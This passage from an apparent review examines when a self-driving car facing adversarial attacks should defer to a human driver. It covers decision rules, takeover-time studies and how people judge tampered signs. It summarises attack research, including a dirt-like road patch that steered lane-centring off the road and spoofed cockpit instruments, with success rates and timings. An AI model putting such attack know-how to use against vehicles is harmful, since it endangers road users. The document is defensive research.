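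Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot reliably choose between known answers, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. They put adversarial inputs in the novelty group. One reason to have a separate detector, or stand-alone rejector, is that it can screen for novelty before the input reaches the model. But because it has no information about the model's mistakes, it will also reject some unusual inputs that the model would have handled correctly.

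### Learning where the expert errs

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method that allows for a fallible person. Their system has a classifier, which gives an answer f(x) to an input x, and a rejector r(x), which equals 1 if the system defers to the expert and 0 if it does not. If y is the correct answer and e is the expert's answer, the deferral loss in its simplest form is

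E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{e ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here E means the average over all inputs, and each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The loss is therefore the team's error rate, counting the machine's errors on the inputs it keeps and the expert's errors on those it passes on. The best possible policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about that input. If every deferral instead adds the same fixed penalty to the loss, the problem reduces to Chow's.

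This comparison requires more than average accuracy. Suppose that a driver and a classifier each read 95 per cent of signs correctly, but the driver's errors come mostly at night and the classifier's mostly on dirty signs. A system that had only the two averages would have no basis for choosing between them. One that had also learned where the driver errs could give dirty signs to the driver, keep the night-time ones, and be more accurate than either alone.

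Knowing the expert's weaknesses also changes what the classifier should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe a classifier that must classify two groups of data with one straight line, although no single line works for both. Trained alone, it learns a compromise that may suit neither group. If the expert handles the larger group perfectly, the classifier should ignore that group and fit the other. In 200 simulated trials of a similar problem, their method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that trained the classifier without regard to the expert.

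One method treats "defer" as an extra class. Training rewards the network for giving the correct label on every example, and also for deferring on examples that the expert got right. It therefore requires a record of which examples the expert got right and wrong.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs used in the early detector experiments. Fifty crowdworkers had labelled each test image, and the researchers simulated an average person by drawing at random from those labels. This simulated person was right 95.2 per cent of the time overall, 91.0 per cent on cats and 97.8 per cent on horses. A system that estimated the machine's and the person's confidence separately scored 95.1 per cent, no better than the person alone. The new method scored 96.3 per cent.

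To get that result, the system passed almost half of the images to the person. The experiment did not penalize deferral, but a car that handed over at every second sign would be unusable. The gain of about one percentage point over the person alone was measured on untampered photographs.

For attacked signs, the corresponding training data would be records of what drivers do when a car hands over during an attack. Researchers can generate thousands of attacked images by computer, but each record requires a person in a simulator or a car. Mozannar and Sontag also note that an expert may have information the machine lacks. A driver is more likely to have such information than a remote assistant.

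### Delegation when sensors fail

Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, applied a similar idea to driving. They trained a neural network, which they call a manager, to choose at every time step whether a human or an automated driver should control the car. The car followed a fixed path through a T-junction or a crossroads in a simple two-dimensional simulator, and whichever driver had control could only speed up or slow down to avoid other vehicles.

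Both drivers were computer programs that followed the same driving rules and differed only in what they could see. The researchers blocked part of a driver's view, added fog or darkness, or made the automated driver unable to recognise vehicles of a certain colour. The colour failure represented recognition errors, including those that attackers cause. Each type of failure had a mild version, in which the driver could still avoid a collision, and a severe version, in which it could not.

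The manager took both drivers' views as input and learned by trial and error. It gained 100 points if the car reached its goal and lost 100 if the car did not, with small deductions for slow journeys and for switching drivers and immediately switching back.

The trained manager had no avoidable collisions (ones the other driver would have prevented) in any scenario. A manager that chose at random had up to 26 such collisions in a single test configuration. When both drivers had severe failures, no choice could help, and even the trained manager's scores fell sharply.

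The study shows that a system can learn which driver to trust when it has good information about both. It offers little evidence about hₐ or h₀, because no people took part and the simulated human was always ready to take control. A real car also has no access to what the driver sees. The penalty for interruptions was close to zero, so the manager switched drivers often. In one foggy T-junction scenario, it averaged 30.6 ordinary changes of driver and 16.5 immediate reversals per short drive, which is more than a real driver could cope with, although either driver could have completed the drive safely alone.

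### When the person and the machine fail together

The handover rule does not require human and machine errors to be independent, as long as hₐ is the human error rate on flagged attacks. Engineers might instead estimate hₐ from ordinary driving, and that estimate would be too low if inputs that are hard for the machine are also hard for people.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a decision-maker's overall error rate can differ from its error rate when another decision-maker fails. The first errs 10 per cent of the time when the other is right and 60 per cent of the time when the other is wrong. If the other is wrong in a fifth of cases, the first has an overall error rate of 20 per cent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), a third of its error rate when the other fails. In the road example, a true hₐ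 of 0.6 would make the driver worse than the machine, and handing over would do harm even if every flag were right.

Montreuil and colleagues' method learns the two conditional error rates separately. It also selects what information to give the expert, because advice that corrects one expert's mistakes may be useless to another. For a handover, this suggests measuring hₐ separately for each warning message. They tested the method on fact-checking and on buying additional data, so its value for drivers is still unknown.

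### When human error changes

A single value of hₐ or h₀ also does not account for changes in the person's performance. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) draws on a study of radiologists reading mammograms. Their recall, the share of true cases they caught, fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 consecutive readings. The paper's method tracks the expert's workload and adjusts its deferrals accordingly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also deals with experts whose accuracy changes, and draws on research into tired pilots and air traffic controllers.

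The radiologists' miss rate rose by about half, from 22 to 34 per cent. A similar rise in the driver's hₐ, from 0.1 to about 0.155, would raise the break-even value of q only from 0.22 to 0.26 per cent. If h₀ doubled, however, the break-even value would roughly double too, so tiredness does the most harm if it makes drivers clumsier when nothing is wrong.

False alarms may also change hₐ. If Axelsson is right that people learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false, a poor detector reduces the benefit of a handover both because q is low and because the driver stops responding.

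### When the attacker chooses the moment

Every value of q so far depends on an assumed attack rate. In the example, handovers prompted by the 1 per cent detector break even at one attack in about 42,000 encounters, so handing over would become the better choice if attacks were more than 2.4 times as common as assumed. With the one-in-100,000 detector, the break-even point is one attack in about 42 million, so handing over would still be better than carrying on if attacks were 400 times rarer than assumed. A low false alarm rate therefore also makes the decision less sensitive to the attack rate, which nobody knows well.

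National averages can also mislead, because physical attacks are concentrated in particular places. Once someone has tampered with a stop sign, every passing car may encounter the attack until somebody replaces the sign. In a district where one encounter in 100 was an attack, q for the 1 per cent detector would rise from 0.1 to 49 per cent. A fleet operator could look for road signs that many of its cars have flagged, although faded paint might also set off the detector in every passing car.

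An average-case rule minimises expected harm at an assumed attack rate, while a worst-case rule minimises the harm from an attacker's most damaging response. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) uses a worst-case rule. It assumes that the attacker knows the system and the detection threshold and starts the attack at the most damaging time. The defender chooses the threshold that minimises the resulting loss.

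The average-case and worst-case rules can recommend opposite actions. Suppose the driver's hₐ averages 0.1 but is 0.02 in nine-tenths of places and 0.82 in the rest, where a bend or a hill leaves almost no time to react. An attacker who knows this will strike only in the dangerous places. The average-case rule, using 0.1, favours a handover in those places, although the driver would cause harm 82 per cent of the time and the machine only 50 per cent. A worst-case rule would use the value for each place, and the car would stop by itself wherever stopping was safer.

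Worst-case reasoning can also lead to too many handovers. If the car treated every flag as a real attack, it would hand over whenever hₐ was below mₐ, however many false alarms the detector raised. With the 1 per cent detector and no attackers, this policy would cause 90 extra crashes in ten million encounters.

Game theory models how attackers and defenders respond to each other. If cars ignore flags, attacks succeed more often and may become more common. If cars always hand over, some attackers may give up, and almost every remaining handover will be a false alarm. Each policy thus leads attackers to behave in ways that favour the other policy, so the stable solution is often to mix the two at random. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) found such a solution for a defender trying to tell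 a spy from a spammer. The defender picks at random from a set of thresholds, some so high that they would rarely catch anyone. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) cites a related finding that random thresholds may force attackers to use less efficient attacks. Randomising seems harder to justify in a car, because the manufacturer would have to explain to a crash victim why the software ignored a flag that it would have acted on the day before.

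Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared a firm's costs when it configures its detector using decision theory and using game theory. Game theory was usually cheaper, because decision theory takes the attack rate as given and often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. When the two approaches led to similar settings, decision theory did as well or better. Game theory also requires estimates of what attackers gain and lose, which are harder to obtain than an attack rate. A later paper, *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, replied that decision analysis can handle a strategic opponent just as well in many settings. An analyst could do this here by making π and hₐ depend on the car's policy instead of treating them as constants.

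For road signs, both kinds of estimate are hard to make. Unlike a firm that fights fraud, a carmaker has few confirmed attacks to count, and it knows little about what the attackers want. Some may target the deferral rule itself instead of the sign. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) demonstrates that such attacks are possible.

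## Is there enough time for a person to take over?

The probability of harm when a person takes over during an attack (hₐ in the decision rule) depends heavily on how much time they have. A driver who would stop calmly with ten seconds' notice may do nothing useful with two seconds' notice.

### The chain of delays

A handover during an attack has six stages.

1. The detector gathers enough evidence to flag the input.
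2. The car turns the flag into an alert that the driver can see, hear or feel.
3. The driver stops what she was doing and looks at the road.
4. She works out what is happening and what to do.
5. She makes her first deliberate movement of the wheel or a pedal.
6. She brings the car under stable control.

Let D be the detection delay, counted from the moment when the attack first affects how the car drives, and A the time the car needs to issue the alert. R is the takeover time, and S is the further time from the driver's first deliberate action until control is stable. If T is the time from the attack's first effect to the moment when harm becomes unavoidable, the handover works only if

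**D + A + R + S < T**

The time budget is T − D − A, and R + S must not exceed it. The longer the detector spends collecting frames, the less time the driver has. D is negative if the detector flags a tampered object before the car has reacted to it, which gives the driver extra time.

S depends on the task. It is close to zero when the driver only has to stamp on the brake to stop, but longer when the driver has to steer the car accurately back into its lane at speed, which takes more time to get right.

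Most takeover studies instead measure the time budget up to the moment when the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed, but harm becomes unavoidable before then. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop, which it would cover in two seconds without braking. With a "seven-second" budget, a driver who has to stop therefore has only about five seconds to start braking.

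### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. Other studies measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. These times vary little between situations, probably because getting the hands into place is close to a reflex, and they are a weaker indication of whether the driver knows what to do.

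The largest body of evidence comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect. The standard deviation rose with the mean, so takeover times are harder to predict in conditions that slow drivers down.

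These are averages of averages, and two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, later warned against reading them as limits. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), they point out that individual drivers could have been much slower than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people aged 20 to 52 to take over a simulated car at 70 mph when nothing was urgent. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers with a secondary task were slower and varied more. Some drivers were presumably slow because nothing was urgent, so 25.7 seconds is a poor estimate of what anyone needs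 in an emergency. But it suggests how slowly people can respond when an alert does not make the danger obvious, and a flag on a normal-looking road sign may be such an alert.

On real roads the averages are shorter. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues (2019) of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The overall mean was 1.14 seconds, and the mean for each manufacturer was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The difference from simulators is probably due more to the drivers than to the roads, because people who supervise a manufacturer's automated cars are likely to be watching already, with their hands near the wheel, whereas the people in simulators had often been reading or typing.

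Liang and colleagues also stress that takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, younger drivers who had been reading before a non-urgent takeover request took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, a car that allowed only the mean time would give nearly half of them too little time. One driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds, and one in 100 would need more than 9.6.

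### How much time they need

Drivers respond faster when they have less time, so a quick takeover does not prove that they had enough. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues at 120 km/h, drivers given five seconds to take over responded after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds responded after 2.89. When time is short, drivers tend to take over quickly but poorly, and overreact.

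Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Your Interface, Your Control*, a simulator study of 37 people who had to press a button on the wheel before the car gave up control. With time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, they had on average 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds left when they pressed it, which implies response times of 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. Tripling the budget slowed them by only a second, so most of the extra time was left over when they pressed the button.

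That margin matters more than the takeover time itself. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the recommended time budget in each of ten studies. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds, for a total of nearly 9. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies used different tests of success. Experiments most often use 7 seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the situation. A 2021 study by Li, Wang and colleagues compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit.

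This example adds up the stages for a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second. It assumes a detector that waits for ten frames at 20 frames a second, an alert that takes a fifth of a second, and the 4-second buffer. The slow driver is the one-in-20 reader from the calculation above.

| Stage | Average driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Detector collects frames | 0.5 s, 14 m | 0.5 s, 14 m |
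| Car issues the alert | 0.2 s, 6 m | 0.2 s, 6 m |
| Driver reaches first deliberate action | 2.7 s, 75 m | 7 s, 194 m |
| Buffer before the hazard | 4 s, 111 m | 4 s, 111 m |
| Total | 7.4 s, 206 m | 11.7 s, 325 m |

The detector accounts for little of this distance. Halving its delay would save 7 metres, while the difference between the two drivers is 119 metres. Faster detection still matters for short attacks, but in most handovers the person takes longer than the detector.

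More notice helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to improve as the time budget grows, then level off and slowly decline, and they cite a finding by Huang and Pitts that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. This is a problem for attack detection because a driver who looks up and sees an ordinary sign 300 metres away has good reason to think nothing is wrong, and since attacks are rare, she will usually be right.

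They propose an adaptive time budget. The car would predict the current driver's takeover time from cabin cameras, pedal and steering sensors and the state of the traffic, then add a buffer and issue the request early enough. This works for mapped roadworks because the car can choose when to issue the request. In an attack it can't choose, and the driver has only the time left after detection. The car could still use the prediction to recognize when a handover has no chance of succeeding and it should respond by itself.

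### What a better alert can gain

The form of the alert changes the takeover time by a few tenths of a second. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, drivers who were on the phone or watching a video took 2.4 to 2.6 seconds to respond to a visual alert. They took 1.9 to 2.2 seconds when the alert combined at least two of sight, sound and vibration.

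In a second experiment, Gomaa and colleagues tested where to show a visual warning. Their 29 participants typed city names or searched for shapes on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself towards crashes, police operations and roadworks. The warning appeared seven seconds before a collision, either on a head-up display in the driver's line of sight through the windscreen or on a head-down display 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel.

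Drivers who responded were only slightly quicker after a head-up warning than after a head-down one, averaging 2.59 seconds against 2.78. The bigger difference was in missed requests. Drivers missed 3 of 116 head-up warnings (about 3 per cent) and 15 of 116 head-down warnings (about 13 per cent). The average response times leave out these misses, which are the worst outcomes. When the researchers counted each miss as the full seven seconds, the head-up advantage grew from about 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Drivers also kept closer to an ideal path after a head-up warning.

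Gomaa and colleagues' results favour head-up warnings over head-down ones for both reaction time and driving quality. The one exception was on the harder, faster rural roads, where drivers reacted slightly more slowly to head-up warnings, but that difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore odd that they suggest head-down warnings for urgent hazards, where reaction time matters most, and head-up warnings where driving quality matters more. On this evidence, a head-up warning with a sound seems the safer choice for an urgent flag.

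They also recommend a time budget of 8 seconds in simple surroundings and 12 in complex ones. This is sensibly cautious, but the experiment gives it limited support. Drivers felt more rushed with 4 seconds than with 12, but the length of the budget did not significantly affect where they looked or how they steered and held their speed. The researchers also found no sign that a long budget helped more in complex surroundings. The participants were in their mid-twenties on average and knew that requests were coming. Gomaa and colleagues accept that people on real roads might be slower after hours without a request.

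### A first action is not a safe takeover

Takeover time is measured until the driver acts, and that action may be wrong. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car, which develop at different rates. A driver who glances up and answers "I'm ready" may have understood the scene or may just be complying. Feng cites Pipkorn and colleagues (2023), who observed drivers in real traffic responding to takeover requests with a sequence of actions, so no single moment marks the change of control.

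Even a driver who understands the situation may steer badly at first. Russell, Harbott and colleagues studied this in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, with 22 drivers in an experimental car on a track. According to R&D World's *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior* (2016), each driver covered a 15-second course with a straight and a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. After four such runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 for the next ten. This ratio is how far the steering wheel turns for each degree that the road wheels turn, so the same hand movement now turned the car much more sharply. The change imitated the more sensitive feel of steering at a higher speed.

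The researchers told the drivers about the change in advance and let them try the steering on the straight. The drivers' lane changes still differed markedly from their earlier ones, and they visibly wobbled the wheel to correct themselves. When the original steering returned for six final runs, they had to adjust again, and at first they turned the wheel too little. This happens because a warning gives people explicit knowledge of the change, but the motor system that controls their hands learns only from experience.

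Nobody left the course, and the ratio changed far more than it would in most handovers. But these drivers had a warning, a plan and a clear stretch to practise on, and a driver who takes over during an attack might have none of these. That driver may have last steered at 50 km/h in town and then have to take over at 110 km/h on a motorway, with the car already heading for the edge of its lane. Stanford Bio-X quotes Harbott as saying that each method of handover will need its own detailed research.

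The same after-effect would follow a false flag, and a few seconds of clumsy steering at speed would raise h₀, the risk in a needless takeover. If the flag concerns only a sign, the car could reduce that risk by continuing to steer while prompting the driver to brake or confirm a stop.

### Attacks that leave no time

The best-documented attack that works faster than a driver can react is on lane centring, which steers a car along the middle of its lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) showed that an altered patch of road that looks like ordinary dirt can make the steering system misread the lane. They tested the attack on OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centring system used in production cars, in 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real drives. At least 97.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and the car left its lane after 0.9 seconds on average. In a separate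 test with a real car, they replayed the attack's effect on the steering, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even though its automatic emergency braking was on.

Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds as the average time a driver needs to react to a road hazard. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 69 metres in that time. If the attack worked as fast at that speed, the car would leave its lane after 25 metres and travel another 44 metres before the driver reacted.

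The 2.5-second benchmark is open to question, since many mean takeover times in experiments are shorter, but even a much faster driver would have too little time. The fastest manufacturer average in the real-road data was 0.83 seconds. A driver that fast would have less than a tenth of a second left to steer back, even if the alert came the instant the attack took effect. The improvements in alerts found so far are too small to give drivers enough time.

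A car can leave its lane without crashing. If the hard shoulder is empty, T might be a second or two longer than the time the car takes to cross the line, and a driver who felt the car pull sideways could still recover. T may be barely longer than the crossing time when there is a barrier or an oncoming lorry beside the lane. In simulations of those two cases, the attacked car always crashed.

The remaining way to give the driver enough time is to flag the patch early. The patch is in view before the car reaches it, and *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, by Jiao, Liang and colleagues, reports that the system's confidence in its lane lines fell sharply as the car approached. If a detector used this drop to flag the patch three seconds before the car would leave its lane, the alert would take 0.2 seconds and leave the driver 2.8. A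 driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would begin to steer just as the car reached the line. Half of all drivers, or slightly fewer, would start later. Jiao and colleagues instead used the drop in confidence to trigger an automatic change in steering and speed, which cut the sideways deviation by 55 to 90 per cent.

Drivers are unlikely to step in without a flag. Sato and colleagues showed 100 licensed drivers images of the road ahead and asked whether they would take over. Fewer than 25 per cent said yes to images from one second before the car would leave its lane, just before the attack took effect, even with the most visible version of the patch. Fewer than 20 per cent said yes at 2.5 and 3 seconds before, when most drivers could still have prevented the departure. These were survey answers based on still images, so they describe intentions. But lane centring is a Level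 2 feature that depends on an attentive driver, and attention alone would rarely have helped in this case.

### Attacks that leave time

A tampered sign is a slower threat, because the car does nothing wrong until it should have started to brake. The time the driver has to take over depends on how far away the detector flags the sign. For the car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h, hard braking takes about 14 metres, so a flag 40 metres from the line leaves the driver 1.9 seconds to start braking, which is too little for the average driver in the meta-analysis.

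| Distance at which the alert sounds | Time left to begin braking at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.8 s |
| 40 m | 1.9 s |
| 52 m | 2.7 s |
| 111 m | 7 s |
| 150 m | 9.8 s |

The average driver would have enough time to take over if the alert came at 52 metres, and the slow reader would need it at 111 metres. In the road test of the multi-task detector described earlier, the alerts came at 25 and 20 metres. To make a handover feasible for this kind of attack, detectors would need to classify signs that are still only a few pixels wide, and at that size false alarms and missed attacks are both probably more common. A less drastic option is for the car to slow down as soon as a sign seems at all suspect, since at 30 km/h the same 40 metres would leave more than four seconds.

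A slow drift in a car's estimate of its own position takes time to detect, which leaves the driver less time to take over. Sato and colleagues calculate that a car on an American highway has to move about 0.74 metres sideways before it leaves its lane. If a false position signal moves the car sideways at 10 centimetres a second, it will cross the line after about seven seconds. A detector that tolerates errors of up to half a metre, because ordinary positioning errors can be that large, will flag the drift after five seconds and leave the driver little more than two. A detector that reacted at 20 centimetres would leave more than five seconds, or nearly eleven if the drift were half as fast.

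## Does the person judge the attacked input correctly?

A driver who takes over in time can still cause a crash if she misreads the scene. That mistake contributes to hₐ, the risk of harm when a person takes over during an attack, and few researchers have studied it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with people. Their search relied partly on keywords and may have missed some, but probably not thousands. They point out that an attack that fools the machine has only partly succeeded if a person can overrule it.

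To overrule the car, a driver has to see what is really there. Unless the car warns her, she also has to notice that it has made a mistake. People seem to be good at seeing what is there and much worse at noticing the car's mistakes.

### How car owners judge tampered scenes

Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 car owners in the United States for *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023). Each participant saw four still images: a clean stop sign, the same sign after tampering, a clean local road, and the same road with the dirt-like patch that Sato and colleagues had used to steer cars out of their lane. The researchers did not mention tampering. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that an image showed a stop sign or clear lane lines, that an AI system would recognise them, and that a human driver or an AI system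 would get through safely.

Participants rated the tampered scenes lower than the clean ones, so they could see a difference, although the researchers never asked them to identify the tampered scenes. They rated the AI below human drivers overall but still overrated it. Their average ratings of the AI on tampered images were above the midpoint of the scale. On the dirty road, they saw no clear gap between the AI and a human driver in finding the lane lines, even though attacks with such a patch had nearly always succeeded in Sato and colleagues' tests. Garcia and colleagues (2022), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, found that people trusted an AI system's ability to recognise a tampered stop sign more than expected.

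Each participant then watched one of two 11-second videos of a simulated drive and imagined supervising the car. In the dirty-road video, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit a truck. Of the 43 people who watched it, 28 blamed an error or confusion in the AI and 24 mentioned the state of the road. Several thought the patch was ice. A driver who takes over believing the car is skidding may avoid steering or braking hard, even though the tyres have normal grip and the car needs a firm correction.

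In the stop-sign video, the car failed to recognise the sign and overshot it without hitting anything. Of the 57 viewers, 54 said the car or the AI had stopped at the sign, although at least ten of them also said the AI had failed to stop or that a human had stepped in. Only three mentioned anything wrong with the sign, and 25 seemed not to understand why anyone would need to take over. Zhang and colleagues suggest that viewers saw no violation because human drivers often overshoot stop signs. The size and angle of the sign in the video may also have hidden the tampering.

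Viewers of both videos tended to reject the idea of a deliberate attack. This may not matter much at a junction, since a driver can brake for a stop sign without suspecting an attack. Failing to notice that the car is about to run the sign is worse, because the driver then has no reason to take over. A flag would give her a reason, and 34 of the 43 dirty-road viewers asked for an alert. Among the stop-sign viewers, 20 wanted the car to mention the stop sign explicitly. A car that has misread the sign cannot do that, but it could display its reading for the driver to compare with the sign.

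The participants looked at pictures and videos on a screen and did not drive. Their answers show what people believe about such situations, but they can't give a value for hₐ.

### Images that mislead people as well

Experiments on altered photographs largely support Song and colleagues' assumption that people can still read a subtly altered sign.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut off further visual processing. The participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures contained changes that fooled several image classifiers. As a control, the researchers turned the same changes upside down, which altered the picture just as much but had almost no effect on classifiers.

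People made more mistakes with the attacked pictures than with the clean or control pictures. The changes also made a particular wrong answer more likely. When neither button was right, for instance when the picture showed an aeroplane and the choices were cat and dog, people chose the label that the changes favoured more often than chance. But the changes were large enough to see, and typical pictures from the experiment did not fool people with unlimited time.

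The effects were small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports on what appear to be the same 38 people, whose error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with attacked pictures than with control pictures. In a separate test with unlimited viewing time, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5 per cent of attacked pictures and 8.9 per cent of control pictures. The changes may have caused some of that difference simply by covering up useful details.

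Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller changes. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture, such as an omelette, and asked which looked more like something else, such as a cat. With the smallest changes, people chose the version altered to look like the thing named in the question on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network chose it on 85.3 per cent. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors, even with changes eight times larger.

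Reading a road sign is much more like naming a picture than choosing which omelette looks more like a cat. Even a quick glance at a sign lasts several times longer than 63 milliseconds. For attacks like these, the driver seems unlikely to make the same mistake as the car.

That could change as classifiers improve. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) confirms that small changes made to fool ordinary classifiers barely affect people's judgements. But equally small changes made to fool classifiers trained to resist attack strongly altered what people reported seeing. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal lecture demonstration in which both a robust system and most human observers mistook an altered picture of a house for a road. Neither paper tested road signs, but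 both suggest that an attack on a robust classifier may have to change features that people also rely on. If carmakers adopt such classifiers, fewer attacks should succeed, but those that do may be more likely to fool the driver too.

Studies disagree on whether people can predict a machine's mistakes, such as a car reading a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed limit sign. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could reliably anticipate how a machine would label a wide range of misleading images, and suggests that they might help defend against attacks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found only weak agreement between people and machines, which fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and possible answers. The later result makes it risky to rely on a driver's guess, and is another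 reason for the car to display its own reading of the sign.

People are also poor at spotting tampering. In a test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew to look for alterations identified 42 per cent of the altered images, and 27 per cent when the changes were smaller. A fleet operator should therefore ask a remote assistant what the sign says, which most people can answer, rather than whether the image looks genuine.

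### Pilots with false instruments

The best evidence on trained people comes from aviation, where researchers have given pilots false readings instead of altered pictures. For *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 airline pilots trained on the Airbus A320. Each flew alone in a simulator running on two desktop computers, while an experimenter pressed buttons on request and relayed messages from air traffic control. After a practice flight, the pilots made three flights of about half an hour, with a different attack on each and the same order for everyone. They knew the study was about cyber security, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

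One attack set off a false alarm in the ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots to pull up if they are about to hit terrain. The alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground on a safe approach. Twenty pilots aborted the landing and described the decision as automatic because procedure requires it. The other ten landed, seven of them because they had judged the alarm to be false. Several said that good weather had made this possible. On the second approach, 11 of the 20 who had aborted switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one aborted again, then switched it off on the third approach.

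The 20 pilots who aborted did not misjudge anything important, because an unnecessary climb uses fuel and takes a few minutes, while ignoring a true alarm could kill everyone on board.

Another attack targeted the collision-avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and orders the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. The researchers created a series of false aircraft. All but one of the pilots followed the system's orders while it was on its full setting. Eventually 26 of the 30 lowered the setting, after obeying 4.5 orders on average. Fifteen of them turned off the orders but kept the warnings, and 11 switched the system off, which left them with no warning of real aircraft. Six pilots made additional manoeuvres to avoid the false traffic, and two flew back to the airport they had left.

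Most of the pilots worked out that the traffic was false. Some noticed that the intruders moved strangely or that the air traffic controller could not see them. Others were suspicious of the number of orders, since they normally get one a year at most. But pilots must obey these orders within seconds, so they kept climbing and descending steeply in response to aircraft they doubted were real. Recognising a false reading helps little if the rules or a lack of time prevent the person from acting on that judgement.

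The last of the three attacks faked the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway at a fixed angle, and no alarm sounded. The false signal had the correct angle but ran about 107 metres too high, so the aircraft would have touched down roughly two kilometres past the correct point. Four pilots noticed the problem and landed by sight. The other 26 aborted their first approach at an average height of 930 feet and 1.1 miles from touchdown, with little more than a minute left before landing.

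Many pilots said that everything had seemed fine at first and that the problem became clearer when they could see the approach lights. These lights beside the runway show two red and two white when an aircraft is at the right height, and four white when it is too high. The researchers had expected pilots to come out of the cloud at around 1,000 feet, and pilots on average decided to abort just below that height. They seem to have recognised the false signal almost as soon as they could see something the attacker had not falsified.

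The 26 pilots then had good alternatives. Nine flew an approach based on satellite navigation, eight kept using only the landing system's sideways guidance, six landed visually, two relied on radar guidance from the ground, and one used a different radio beacon. Some pilots warned that in very poor visibility the lights would appear too late to help. Others thought a signal leading to a point short of the runway would be more dangerous, because the approach might look normal until the last moment.

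All 30 pilots handled the three attacks without a major incident, but they were expecting some sort of attack. Most felt limited by the simulator, mainly because they had no second pilot and the controls were not those of an Airbus. A second pilot might have caught errors sooner, so the study could understate what a normal crew can do.

### When nobody suspects an attack

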